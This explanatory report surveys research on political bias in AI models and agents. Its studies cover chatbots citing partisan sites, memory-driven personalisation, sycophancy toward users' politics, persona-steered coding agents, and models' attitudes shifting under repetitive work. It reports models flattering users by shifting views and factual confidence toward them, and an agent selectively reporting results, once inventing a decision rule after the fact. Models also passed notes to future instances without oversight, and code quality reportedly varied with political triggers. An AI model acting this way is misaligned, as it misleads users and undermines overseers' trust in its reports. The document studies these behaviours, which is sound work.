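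If a model judges a source partly by how its name looks, an impostor can also exploit this by inventing a convincing name. GPT-4.1 Nano picked Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when given its name, but only 53% of the time when given its handle on the social network X, @apfactcheck.

The 12 models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers gave them articles instead of having them search for their own. The larger models had stronger preferences, so current agents may have even stronger ones, but that is a guess.

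### Why five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party

Japan held a snap election for its lower house on 8 February 2026, after a campaign of only 13 days. Voters cast one of their ballots for a party instead of a person, and eleven parties were competing. During the last week, Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, asked five AI systems which party to support. The systems were GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which could search X as well as the web.

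The researchers sent 36,300 queries by repeating 1,100 synthetic voter profiles across models and days. Each profile included a gender, one of eleven regions, and an urban or rural home. Most also included a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on one of twelve issues, which was described as the voter's most important issue. The researchers prompted the models in Japanese to search the web and name one party.

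Without an opinion in the profile, four of the five systems recommended the Communist Party in less than 2% of their answers, and GPT-5 Mini did so in 7.3%. Three of the five recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party in 41–50% of theirs. A single left-leaning opinion could change this almost completely:

| Left-leaning opinion | Change in Communist recommendations, lowest to highest of the five systems (percentage points) |
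|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations | +34 to +100 |
| Keep the pacifist constitution | +37 to +98 |
| Be cautious about an espionage law | +57 to +92 |
| Don't raise defence spending | +58 to +87 |
| Remove the consumption tax on food | −7 to +6 |
| Accept more foreign workers | −7 to +6 |

The last two rows show that the pattern didn't hold for every issue. Every party but one wanted some cut in the consumption tax, so that opinion didn't point to any particular party. Support for foreign workers raised GPT-5 Mini's recommendations of the Liberal Democrats by 72 points. Gender, by comparison, changed the Liberal Democrats' share by at most 7 points.

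On the other issues, policy alone can't explain why the Communists did so well. At least one other party shared each of their left-leaning positions, usually the Social Democratic Party and often Reiwa Shinsengumi, a newer left-wing party. A voter who wanted to keep the constitution unchanged could have chosen any of the three. A model picking among them at random would have named the Communists about a third of the time.

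Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to the pages that AI systems can reach. The Communist Party publishes its newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata* (Red Flag), on a website that is open to everyone, including AI companies' software. Many large Japanese news organisations, worried about copyright, use a file called robots.txt to ask such software not to access their sites. An agent looking for election news may therefore find the party's account of an issue more easily than an independent newspaper's.

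The researchers first checked this explanation by counting the links in the answers. The party's website was the second most cited site for GPT-5 Mini and for the version of Grok that searched only the web, and the third most cited for the version that also searched X. Party websites were the most common type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, while national newspapers were the most common in 13%.

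Miyazaki and Hall also gave the models 30 web addresses and asked whether each belonged to the news media or to public relations. The models nearly always labelled newspapers and broadcasters correctly, but they often labelled *Akahata*, a newspaper owned by a party in the election, as news. Miyazaki and Hall don't treat this as a plain error, since *Akahata* has a masthead, news reports and signed editorials.

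These findings show that the party's pages reached the models, but they don't show that the pages caused the recommendations. Some other results are hard to reconcile with the explanation. The two versions of Grok cited national newspapers more than any other type of source, yet Grok's recommendations moved furthest towards the Communists on several issues, including the constitution. Grok's citations also show that the newspapers' barriers were far from complete.

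In March, the researchers checked this more directly by repeating the test with web search switched off. Left-leaning opinions still moved all four retested models towards the Communist Party. The effect became much weaker in Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini but stayed about the same or grew slightly in GPT-4o Mini and Grok.

Newer and larger models gave similar results. With search on, left-leaning opinions raised Communist recommendations by 39 to 60 points in Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Turning search off changed the increase from 56 to 60 points for GPT-5.4 and from 43 to 42 for Claude. Gemini can't be compared because it refused nearly every request without search. If a model makes the same choice without search, the pages it finds can't be the main reason for that choice.

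Stanford APARC is therefore too confident when it summarizes the study's results as "driven by which sources models can access". *Akahata*'s open pages may still have affected the models during training, because software that collects training text can read them as easily as a search tool can. The Communist Party is also more than a century old, while Reiwa dates from 2019, so the models may have learned more about the Communists. The study doesn't separate these possibilities.

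A stronger test would remove the party's website from the search results for half of the queries and give the models full access to the newspapers for the other half. The study comes closest to this when it compares two versions of Grok. Adding posts from X to the search changed no party's share by more than 2 points, and Reiwa gained the most.

Blocked newspapers remain a problem even if they don't explain this case. The correction that Xiao and colleagues propose can't recover documents that the agent has no chance of opening, so in that case it gives a range instead of one number. Suppose an agent can't reach half of the pool, and the half it can reach has an average score of 0.5. The average for the whole pool could be anything from −0.25 to 0.75, so the full evidence could support either side.

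### Partisan sites that look like local news

*Akahata* names its owner openly, but many American political sites don't. Journalists call these sites "pink slime", after a filler made from beef trimmings. GBH's *Local editors worry pink slime journalism poses real danger* (2025) describes them as sites that imitate traditional local news organisations but are created and funded by partisan groups.

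In September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of how seven chatbots handle news sites. Its election prompts involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of all answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

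ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. Copilot and Perplexity were at 54.2%, Claude at 50%, Gemini at 41.7% and Meta AI at 37.5%. These figures imply 24 answers per chatbot, so Copilot and Claude differ by only one answer, while ChatGPT and Grok differ by ten, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Readers following Alaska's Senate race can't tell from the names of two websites who owns them. The Alaska Independent belongs to a group called American Independent Media, and the Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation, which is aligned with the Republicans. The Juneau Independent, a real local news organisation that investigated the two sites, had to explain that it had no connection with the Alaska Independent.

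Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard notes that the progressive networks published much more during the period, which could explain the gap. If they published three times as many relevant articles, a chatbot that picked articles at random would produce about the same ratio. To detect a preference for left-leaning sites, the auditors would have needed to compare the citations with everything the chatbots could have cited, as the pool target does.

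NewsGuard, whose analysts wrote the audit, has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. This matters more for its judgement about which sites deserve a warning than for the citation counts, which anyone can check by opening the links. The prompts involved sites that NewsGuard had already identified, so the 48.2% isn't an estimate for election questions in general. The audit counted citations and didn't measure factual errors, which are a separate risk when people use chatbots as voter guides.

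A month later, a separate NPR investigation found the same weakness in ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive House races, and that 19 of the responses, about half, cited a network of sites promoting Democrats. When asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat, Sean McCann, first and credited him with the most detailed published plan. Its source was the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann.

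The Beacon's source code labels its pages as news articles. Few visitors will see that label, but search software can read it. NPR couldn't find out who runs the network. McCann may well have had the most detailed plan, but ChatGPT's answer depended on a site that covered no other candidate.

Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that Google's products avoided promoting these sites. A developer can therefore reduce the problem while such sites still exist. But it may have to do so repeatedly, since Gemini cited other partisan sites in response to ten of NewsGuard's 24 prompts.

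### Are search engines more balanced?

A voter who distrusts an agent's sources can use a search engine instead, but its rankings also determine which pages people see first. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) compared the two before the 2024 European Parliament and American presidential elections in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*. Their software imitated human users in five European countries and 15 American counties. It collected about 4,360 pages of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, along with 205 answers from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot.

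The researchers used neutral queries, such as "European elections 2024", and counted the parties, politicians and issues in the headlines and web addresses of the search results and in the full text of the chatbots' answers. In Europe, the search results mentioned the radical right more than any other political family. On Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, it received more mentions than all the others combined. For Google, the researchers compared the mentions with polls, past election results and news coverage, and none of these explained the radical right's high share.

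In the United States, the researchers also searched for the election's most important issues. In Google's results, 83% of the issues mattered more to Republican voters. The figure fell to 62% without the economy, a major issue for both parties. The other three search engines were more balanced.

The chatbots' answers were more balanced overall, though ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right most often in Europe. These results measure attention rather than approval, so a headline about a scandal in a far-right party counts as a mention, just as a friendly interview does. The sample of chatbot answers was also small, and the chatbots refused some questions.

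The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because the version of ChatGPT in the study did not search the web. Copilot did, and the American issues it listed closely resembled those in the results from Bing, Microsoft's own search engine. With so few answers, the resemblance is only suggestive, but we would expect it if an agent takes on the leanings of the search engine it uses.

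## Do agents give different political answers to different people?

The same agent can give two people different political answers to the same question, because its harness may supply a memory of each user. Two studies from autumn 2026 measured this effect. One, a controlled experiment, found that a single remembered sentence about the user changed which sources the agents cited. The other, which used real ChatGPT accounts, found that memory moved answers slightly towards the user's party without substantially changing the sources. Models often adapt their answers much more when a tester states the user's politics outright.

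### One remembered sentence

Hagar used the TRACE testing framework described earlier to ask agents five questions about the 2026 midterm elections, such as which party would win the Senate and whether fraud was likely to help decide the result. For each question, the search tool returned the same ten articles whatever query the agent wrote: three from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones, three from right-leaning ones, and one that promoted a false or unsupported claim. Because the search results were fixed, any consistent difference had to come from which articles the model chose.

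Six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, answered each question under ten conditions. In one, the agent had no memory of the user. In the other nine, the harness inserted a short memory in a hidden message just before the question. In four of these memories, the user was a Republican, a Democrat, a college professor or a real estate broker. In three, the user liked to read a particular left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning publisher. In the last two, the user distrusted the mainstream media or kept a houseplant on their desk. Each model answered each question ten times under each condition, for a total of 3,000 trials.

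Hagar scored the partisan balance of the first three articles that each answer cited:

balance = (R − L) / n

Each answer's score is (R − L)/n, where n is the number of articles cited, up to three, and R and L are how many of those articles lean right and left. An answer that cites two left-leaning articles and one right-leaning article scores (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33. Replacing one of the left-leaning articles with a right-leaning one would raise the score to +0.33.

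Without memory, all six models scored left of zero, from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The table shows how far each memory moved the score, averaged across the models.

| What the agent remembered about the user | Change in partisan balance |
|---|---|
| Identifies as a Republican | +0.125 |
| Distrusts the mainstream media | +0.123 |
| Keeps a houseplant | +0.013 |
| Works as a real estate broker | −0.03 |
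| Identifies as a Democrat | −0.035 |
| Works as a college professor | −0.04 |

Only the first two changes were statistically significant. The Republican shift is equivalent to replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in about one in five answers. The two jobs tested whether models infer a user's party from indirect clues, since professor is among the most Democratic occupations in the United States and real estate broker among the most Republican. The models showed no sign of doing so.

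Hagar suggests that the Democratic memory had little effect because the citations already leaned left and had less room to move further. But each question had three left-leaning articles available, so an agent could have reached −1. Alternatively, models may already treat an unknown questioner as left-leaning, as Törnberg and Schimmel proposed, so a memory that the user is a Democrat would add little information.

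Naming a favourite publisher in the memory had a much larger effect. It raised the share of answers that cited the publisher among the first three sources by 33 percentage points for left-leaning and centrist publishers and by 39 points for right-leaning ones. For GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the right-leaning publisher's share rose from 24% to 78%. The Claude models usually cited six or seven of the ten articles anyway, so the memory mostly moved the favoured publisher up the list. The GPT models cited about three, so the memory often added a publisher they would otherwise have left out.

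In the memory about media distrust, the user was also developing a theory about the integrity of the election. This memory raised the share of answers citing the article with the false or unsupported claim by 6.3 points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 24% to 54%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 26% to 20%, and the three OpenAI models never cited these articles.

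Hagar's citation count includes answers that cite an article in order to criticise it. To rebut a user's theory, an agent may need to cite an article that promotes it. Almost all of the extra citations came after the first three sources. The count doesn't measure how often Opus warned its reader, which is the important question.

Much of a single model's result may be chance. The houseplant memory made no detectable difference on average, but it moved Opus's citations 0.13 to the right, further than the Republican memory did (0.07). Each model's score for one memory is based on at most 50 pairs of answers, so the averages across six models are more trustworthy than any one model's result.

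### The same questions in 160 real accounts

The Algorithms+Elections Project tested how the memories ChatGPT has built up about real users affect the partisan slant of its answers. Its 160 participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. They first told the researchers their party and how they intended to vote, which the researchers did not pass on to ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent each question through the participant's own account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the four answers for partisan slant without being told which had used memory.

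Repeating each question separates the effect of memory from chance. Suppose the ratings of one answer with memory and one without differ by 0.7 points. Memory could have caused that difference, or it could be the ordinary difference between any two answers. If two answers without memory differ by 0.6 points on average, memory accounts for only the remaining 0.1. The project did this subtraction with all four answers, so chance variation should cancel out across many users and questions.

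After the subtraction, memory changed an answer's slant by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale from −3 to +3. The change was largest for questions about the news. Answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party, or a little under 0.1 points. The evidence for this result is weaker (p < 0.05, compared with p < 0.001 for the first). These results are preliminary, and the numbers may change as the project refines its methods and data.

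The project summarises the first result as "Personalized responses contain more partisan slant", but it measured how much memory changes the slant, and a change can also make an answer more balanced. In one of its examples, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs asked whom to vote for in the Senate race, and the answer scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. In the other, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer that scored 0 without memory. With memory, the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Both changes are many times larger than the average, so neither is typical.

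Only two of the 576 answers about voting made an outright recommendation. Both came with memory on, but two cases are too few to show that memory caused them. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, so the slant seems to come mainly from what the answers emphasised. The Algorithms+Elections Project reports that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

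Even with memory switched off, the model often still has access to the account holder's full name and approximate location. If ChatGPT also adapts its answers to those, the comparison misses that part of the personalisation.

### Why only one study found different sources

The studies gave the models very different information, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Hagar's agents received one clear sentence, such as "The user identifies as a Republican", immediately before a political question. A real memory is longer and less focused. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella analysed the ChatGPT histories of more than 1,200 people. The 766 who had any stored memories had 12,112 in total, or about 16 each on average. If one of those memories records that the user votes Republican and the rest concern recipes, spreadsheets and a bad knee, the political one may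 have much less influence than Hagar's single sentence. Many accounts may contain no political statement.

Hagar's largest effect also came from a kind of memory that few people are likely to have, a stated liking for a particular outlet such as the Washington Examiner. The fairer comparison is with the memory that the user is a Republican, which changed about one article in one of every five answers, even when the agent had just read that memory. A weaker version of that effect could easily go undetected among 160 users, especially as half of the result would come from Democrats, whose party made little difference to citations in Hagar's experiment.

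Every agent in Hagar's study also had a choice of three left-leaning and three right-leaning publishers, whereas a live search may return few articles from one side. If few are right-leaning, an agent inclined to please a Republican has little to choose from. On the other hand, a live agent can use its memory when it writes the search query, which can change the articles it finds in a way that Hagar's fixed results did not allow. Hagar also did not try to reproduce ChatGPT's system prompt or the way it uses memories.

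The studies also differed in what they measured. Hagar scored citations but not the slant of the text, so the agents may also have changed their emphasis without it affecting the scores. Hagar's results show what a memory can do under favourable conditions, while the Princeton results are the better guide to what ChatGPT users saw in November 2026. Running real users' memories through Hagar's harness, with their permission, would show how much of the gap between the two studies' results comes from the memories.

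### When the user's politics are explicit

People often reveal their politics when they talk to AI models. In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) at the University of Campinas in Brazil tested how much 21 models change their answers to match the user's politics. They wrote 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics with the help of AI models. Each tested model rated every statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) three times, once with no information about the user, once with a system prompt saying the user identified with the left, and once with one saying the user identified with the right.

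For each pair, the researchers subtracted the model's rating of the left-leaning statement from its rating of the right-leaning one. Averaging over all pairs gives a position between −4 and +4. The "chameleon index" adds up how far this position moves for the two kinds of user:

index = |position with left-wing user − position with no information| + |position with right-wing user − position with no information|

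If a model starts at −1 and moves to −2 for a left-wing user and to +1.5 for a right-wing one, its index is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, out of a possible 8.

All 21 models moved towards the user's political views. Most started on the left and crossed to the right when the user was right-wing. The shifts were largest on the economy and public security and smallest on corruption and democratic institutions. A model's size explained almost none of the variation between models.

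A model can have a low index and still flatter every user, because agreeing with both sides of nearly every pair of statements keeps the index near zero. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest index of all, but it agreed with more than 90% of the statements whoever the user was.

The test also can't show what an adapted answer would leave out, because the models could reply only with one of five fixed ratings. Yet an article from the research foundation that funded the study, *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026), describes the responses as omitting facts that conflict with the user's view. That may be true of ordinary conversations, but testing it would require studies of written answers.

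*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng et al., 2026) tested how 13 models commented on short news items that contained evidence for both sides. Three judge models checked whether each comment left out one side's facts or arguments while presenting the other's. This happened in 9% of comments when the model knew nothing about the user, 20% when it had a profile of the user's political group, 28% when the user had stated an opinion, and 39% when it had both the profile and the opinion. The prompt asked for "an opinion" on the news item, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for a neutral summary.

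Some models responded more to a user's group, and others to the user's stated opinion. Llama 3.3 70B moved the most in response to a stated opinion but was among the least responsive to a group profile, while Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, was highly responsive to the profile and moved against the stated opinion. When a user from the group "Committed Conservatives" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still moved almost 7 points to the right on a scale from −10 to +10. This shows that personalisation can replace a person's own view with the typical view of their group, although the exact figures are uncertain because the judges agreed with one another less in tests that combined a profile with an opinion.

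Other research suggests this stereotyping depends mainly on explicit political labels. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models invented biographies that varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberals and conservatives was 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna, and 0.83 to 1.48 for the models with downloadable weights. The other characteristics had very small effects, which fits Hagar's finding about professors and brokers.

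A user can also signal a side through vocabulary. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked the same policy questions in two versions, such as one with "undocumented migrants" and one with "illegal immigrants". In the models with downloadable weights, changing the words switched the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs. The average for three closed models was 4.2%, but in multiple-choice questions GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs and Claude Haiku 5.5 in less than 1%. Building an assumption into the question, such as that immigration strains public services, moved answers further than changing the vocabulary did.

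In *Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026), most models barely changed their answers to yes-or-no questions when a system prompt told them to answer as a left-wing or right-wing person. Their answers changed more when the user's message contained several political questions already answered from one side, and adding more of these examples increased the effect. The second method is closer to a conversation in which the user has already revealed several opinions.

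But when Bianchi and colleagues reversed the wording so that "yes" meant the more conservative answer, most models moved in the opposite direction from the one expected, so their earlier shifts must have depended partly on the form of the questions. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano were among the few that moved in the expected direction both times, and they did so in all six languages tested. GPT-5 nano was also one of the most adaptable models in the Brazilian study, so its adaptation, at least, is unlikely to be specific to one questionnaire.

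All of these tests used single questions. *AI Pandering* (2026) followed longer conversations, in which AI-simulated users with different political outlooks talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the chatbots moved towards their initial views in 60–90% of conversations. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to users on different sides and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views. Simulated users may push their opinions more persistently than real people do, so these rates are not reliable estimates for ordinary conversations.

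### Should an agent adapt to a user's politics?

The case for personalisation is that people's circumstances differ. If a soybean farmer and the owner of an import business both ask how the tariffs have affected the country, they will find different details useful, and an answer that ignores what they do for a living may not help either of them. An agent that cites the publisher a user trusts is also arguably doing what the user wants.

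Adapting to a user can reduce a lean. GPT-6.1 Sol's citations had a balance of −0.36 when it knew nothing about the user. When its memory identified the user as a Republican, the balance rose by 0.24 to about −0.12, which is closer to an even split.

But people don't reliably prefer personalised answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators compared answers written with and without memory, mostly in cases where memory had made a substantial difference. They preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer without it in 41.9%. When the researchers told the models to personalise more aggressively, the share preferring the answer without memory rose to 49.3%. The comparisons weren't specifically about politics, but the results weaken the assumption that more personal answers are better.

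The main political objection to personalisation is that it hides disagreement. Suppose two neighbours ask the same agent about a ballot measure on rent control. One reads mostly about tenants who could stay in their homes, and the other mostly about landlords who stopped building. Each may think they have read the standard summary and wonder how the other could disagree. Partisan newspapers are known by name and reputation, and the neighbours can buy each other's, but neither can see the answer the agent gave the other.

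Users may not know that the agent has adapted to them. Garimella notes that ChatGPT saves memories without a clear point at which the user consents, and that deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily delete the memory made from it. Someone who mentioned a political rally in March may get a slightly different answer about tariffs in October, without seeing any sign that the two are connected.

A developer could also unintentionally make this kind of separation harder to detect. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) studies models that learn from the approval of politically divided users. In an exploratory test, a small Mistral model learned to give different answers to Democrats and Republicans on about 19–24% of questions, while a smaller Qwen model did so on 3–4%. A model that pleases both groups by answering them differently could look moderate on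 average, and an audit that never mentions the user's party would not detect the difference.

Defenders of personalisation can reply that people already choose newspapers, podcasts and friends that agree with them. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare models with other media, so their results don't show that AI creates a more one-sided environment than social media does. The average shift in real ChatGPT accounts was small, but it came from ChatGPT's memory alone, on questions the researchers had written. A user who uses their own loaded wording in a long conversation may see a larger shift.

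Relevance is a better reason for an agent to adapt to a person's situation than to their party. If a user farms soybeans, it makes sense to discuss export markets, but voting Republican is no reason for the agent to be more or less confident about who pays a tariff at the border. The distinction isn't always clear, because a fact such as owning a gun describes a person's circumstances and often their politics too. Still, the changes in factual confidence reported in *AI Pandering* are much harder to defend than a change of topic.

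Sarah Cen, who studied AI models' election answers at MIT, told Fortune (2025) that it could be better to start with "a fairly generic answer" and let the conversation shape what follows. Users would then see the generic answer first and know which of their questions had changed it. Zanoni Dias, who co-wrote the Brazilian study, recommends that users ask for a neutral analysis with arguments for and against. The study didn't test whether that request stops a model from adapting once it knows the user's side.

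## Do political leanings change the work an agent does?

An agent that gives left-leaning answers to a questionnaire won't necessarily do left-leaning work. Few researchers have tested the connection. In the most detailed experiment, two coding agents analysed data on immigration and got about the same results whether or not their prompt gave them an anti-immigration view. But a direct instruction to look for supporting results reversed one agent's usual conclusion.

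### Immigration and the welfare state

Some political scientists expect immigration to reduce public support for social policy, because voters may be less willing to pay for benefits that newcomers also receive. Breznau and colleagues gave 73 research teams the same survey data and asked each to test this hypothesis. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the task to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and to Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent did the task 20 times with no memory of earlier runs. Each time, it wrote a plan, wrote and ran the code, and wrote a conclusion.

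The study separates two layers of this work. The **design layer** is the choice of methods, such as which countries to include and whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants in a country or by recent arrivals. Each combination of choices gives an estimate of how public support changes with immigration. The **verdict layer** is the step of drawing a conclusion from those estimates.

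Suppose an agent has six estimates, one for each area of social policy, and two are negative and statistically significant while four are indistinguishable from zero. If the agent's plan requires at least four significant negative estimates, the agent has to conclude that the data don't support the hypothesis. If the plan contains no rule, the agent can write that the same six estimates point towards the hypothesis.

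With a neutral prompt, Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3, compared with 8 of 72 human teams. Both agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. The agents showed no sign of avoiding a finding that opponents of immigration could use, although models that lean left when a tester forces them to choose might be expected to do so. Only 3.8% of Claude Code's estimates were significantly positive, meaning that support rose with immigration, compared with 19.4% of estimates from a sample of the human teams.

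The researchers then added a persona to the prompt, describing the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who favours tougher immigration laws. The average estimate barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. The human teams most opposed to immigration had averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams.

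The persona seemed to change the agents' methods in different ways. Claude Code included more countries, adding Italy 37.5 percentage points more often. Codex more often used two-way fixed effects, which adjust for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affect all countries at once. But none of these individual changes was statistically significant. Support verdicts rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. Chance could easily produce such differences in 20 runs, but an experiment this small could also miss a moderate effect.

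### An instruction to find support

Under a third prompt, the agents had to explore defensible alternatives and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs (90%), up from 10%. The share of its estimates that were negative and significant rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a change within the margin of error, so a reviewer who checked only the estimates would see little effect from the prompt.

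Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. Claude Code's plans included a rule in 11 runs under the neutral prompt and eight under the new one. Under the new prompt, at least ten of the 12 runs without a rule ended in support, compared with two of nine under the neutral prompt. Claude Code openly loosened its standard in only three runs. In one of them, it invented a counting rule after it had the results.

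Omitting the rule can explain only part of the result. Under the instruction, 18 runs ended in support and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule also ended in support. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. The persona prompt reduced the number of plans with a strict counting rule from six to two, as the instruction did, but only five of its runs ended in support. The instruction apparently changed how Claude Code described its numbers whether or not the plan contained a rule. Asking an agent to write its own rule may therefore offer little protection, and it would be safer for someone else to set the rule before the agent starts.

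The instruction mostly failed to steer Codex. Its support verdicts rose from 3 to 5, and it stated a rule in three plans, up from none. In five runs, up from one, it used a looser test that counted the hypothesis as supported if either measure of immigration gave a significant negative result. Its share of significantly positive estimates fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this fall as a sign that the instruction didn't steer Codex's methods, but significantly positive estimates contradict the hypothesis, so a steered analysis would also have fewer of them. The fall may also be due to chance.

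Claude Code's reversal is better evidence that it follows instructions than that it has a political leaning, because the prompt asked for a selective reading. No prompt gave the opposite instruction, to find that immigration leaves support unchanged or raises it, so the experiment can't show whether Claude Code would help both sides of the immigration debate equally.

### Beliefs matter less than instructions

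A larger study, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, March 2026), found the same difference between giving an agent a belief and giving it a goal. The researchers ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets. One dataset concerned whether Americans who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideological label more closely. The other two concerned red cards in football and programmers' use of AI.

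The model was given one of five personas, ranging from one that described the hypothesis as implausible to one that encouraged the model to keep trying analyses until something supported it. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher with the last persona than with the first on the television question, and as much as 66 points higher on another dataset. Describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference.

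Unlike Alizadeh and colleagues, Bertran and colleagues found that personas shifted the numerical results as well as the conclusions. Claude Code's stable estimates may therefore be particular to that agent or that dataset. An AI auditor caught some of the worst work, rejecting 57% of the runs with the most extreme persona and 23% of those with the neutral one. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models tested, and it rejected a smaller share of its own runs (18%) than of any other model's. Sonnet 4.5 may have done better work, or it may have missed the kinds of errors it makes itself.

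Partisan roles have a clearer effect when a model expresses opinions than when it analyses data. Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, had six models react to media messages as a neutral, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user. The partisan roles made the models' endorsements more polarised. A model has less freedom to play a partisan when analysing data, because it must still run the code and report the results.

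### Does repetitive work change an agent's politics?

An agent's stated politics can also shift while it works. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Imas, Hall and Nguyen, 2026), from Andrew Hall's research lab Free Systems, describes 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model played "Worker C" on a four-person team and had to summarise a technical document.

The researchers varied four conditions independently:

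- **The work.** A manager either accepted the summary quickly with clear feedback or demanded five or six revisions without explaining what was wrong.
- **The pay.** Credits were equal, or unequal because of performance, a coin toss or a rule favouring a system run by humans.
- **The manager's tone** was either respectful or curt.
- **The stakes.** Half of the models read that low performers might be "shut down and replaced".

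Afterwards, each model rated its agreement with political statements from 1 to 7. Models that had gone through the repeated rejections expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system, and their ratings changed the most on the statement that society needs radical restructuring. Sonnet also became more favourable to redistribution and labour unions, but the other two models didn't. Pay and the manager's tone made no large difference.

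The shifts were about 2% to 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points, but Free Systems describes the largest, Sonnet's, as a medium to large effect because its standardised size (Cohen's d) was 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. A model's answers to the same survey often vary little from run to run, so a small shift can produce a large d. If the spread were 0.5 points, for example, a shift of 0.3 points would give a d of 0.6.

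In a follow-up of 320 sessions, the models each wrote a note for a future instance of themselves, and new instances read these notes before doing the easy version of the work. Those that read notes from the repetitive condition also expressed more radical attitudes on average. The notes rarely mentioned politics, but they almost always described the working conditions. In one, Gemini advised the reader to expect arbitrary rules and to "remember the feeling of having no voice". Agents that keep notes between tasks could pass on such text without anyone checking it, though the researchers call the follow-up preliminary.

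Role-play is the simplest explanation, and the researchers largely accept it. A model that has just read five unexplained rejections is continuing a story about a badly treated worker, and its training text contains many such workers with opinions about capitalism. Some of the models' writing also showed awareness that they were being tested. The survey may have encouraged this, since a model asked about unions straight after a dispute with a manager could guess what the researcher was looking for. The repetitive condition was also longer, more monotonous and less fair than the easy one.

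The experiment also did not test whether the models' later work got worse. In an interview for Gilson's *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy* (2026), Hall gave the example of an agent that summarises the news every day and asked whether becoming "more Marxist" would change the summaries. "We really want to connect this to actual behavior," Hall said.

Other research suggests the connection between an agent's political leanings and its work could be weak. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that ten models endorsed in a questionnaire with the values behind their choices in concrete scenarios, and found only limited agreement. The 47 people in the study were no more consistent. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) found that telling web-browsing agents what a user valued steered their decisions, but whatever stood out on the page still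 influenced them strongly. Neither study was specifically about politics.

### Political topics and insecure code

The clearest evidence that politics can affect the quality of non-political work comes from computer security. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, on 50 programming tasks. It varied a phrase in the system prompt that said who the code was for but had no bearing on the task.

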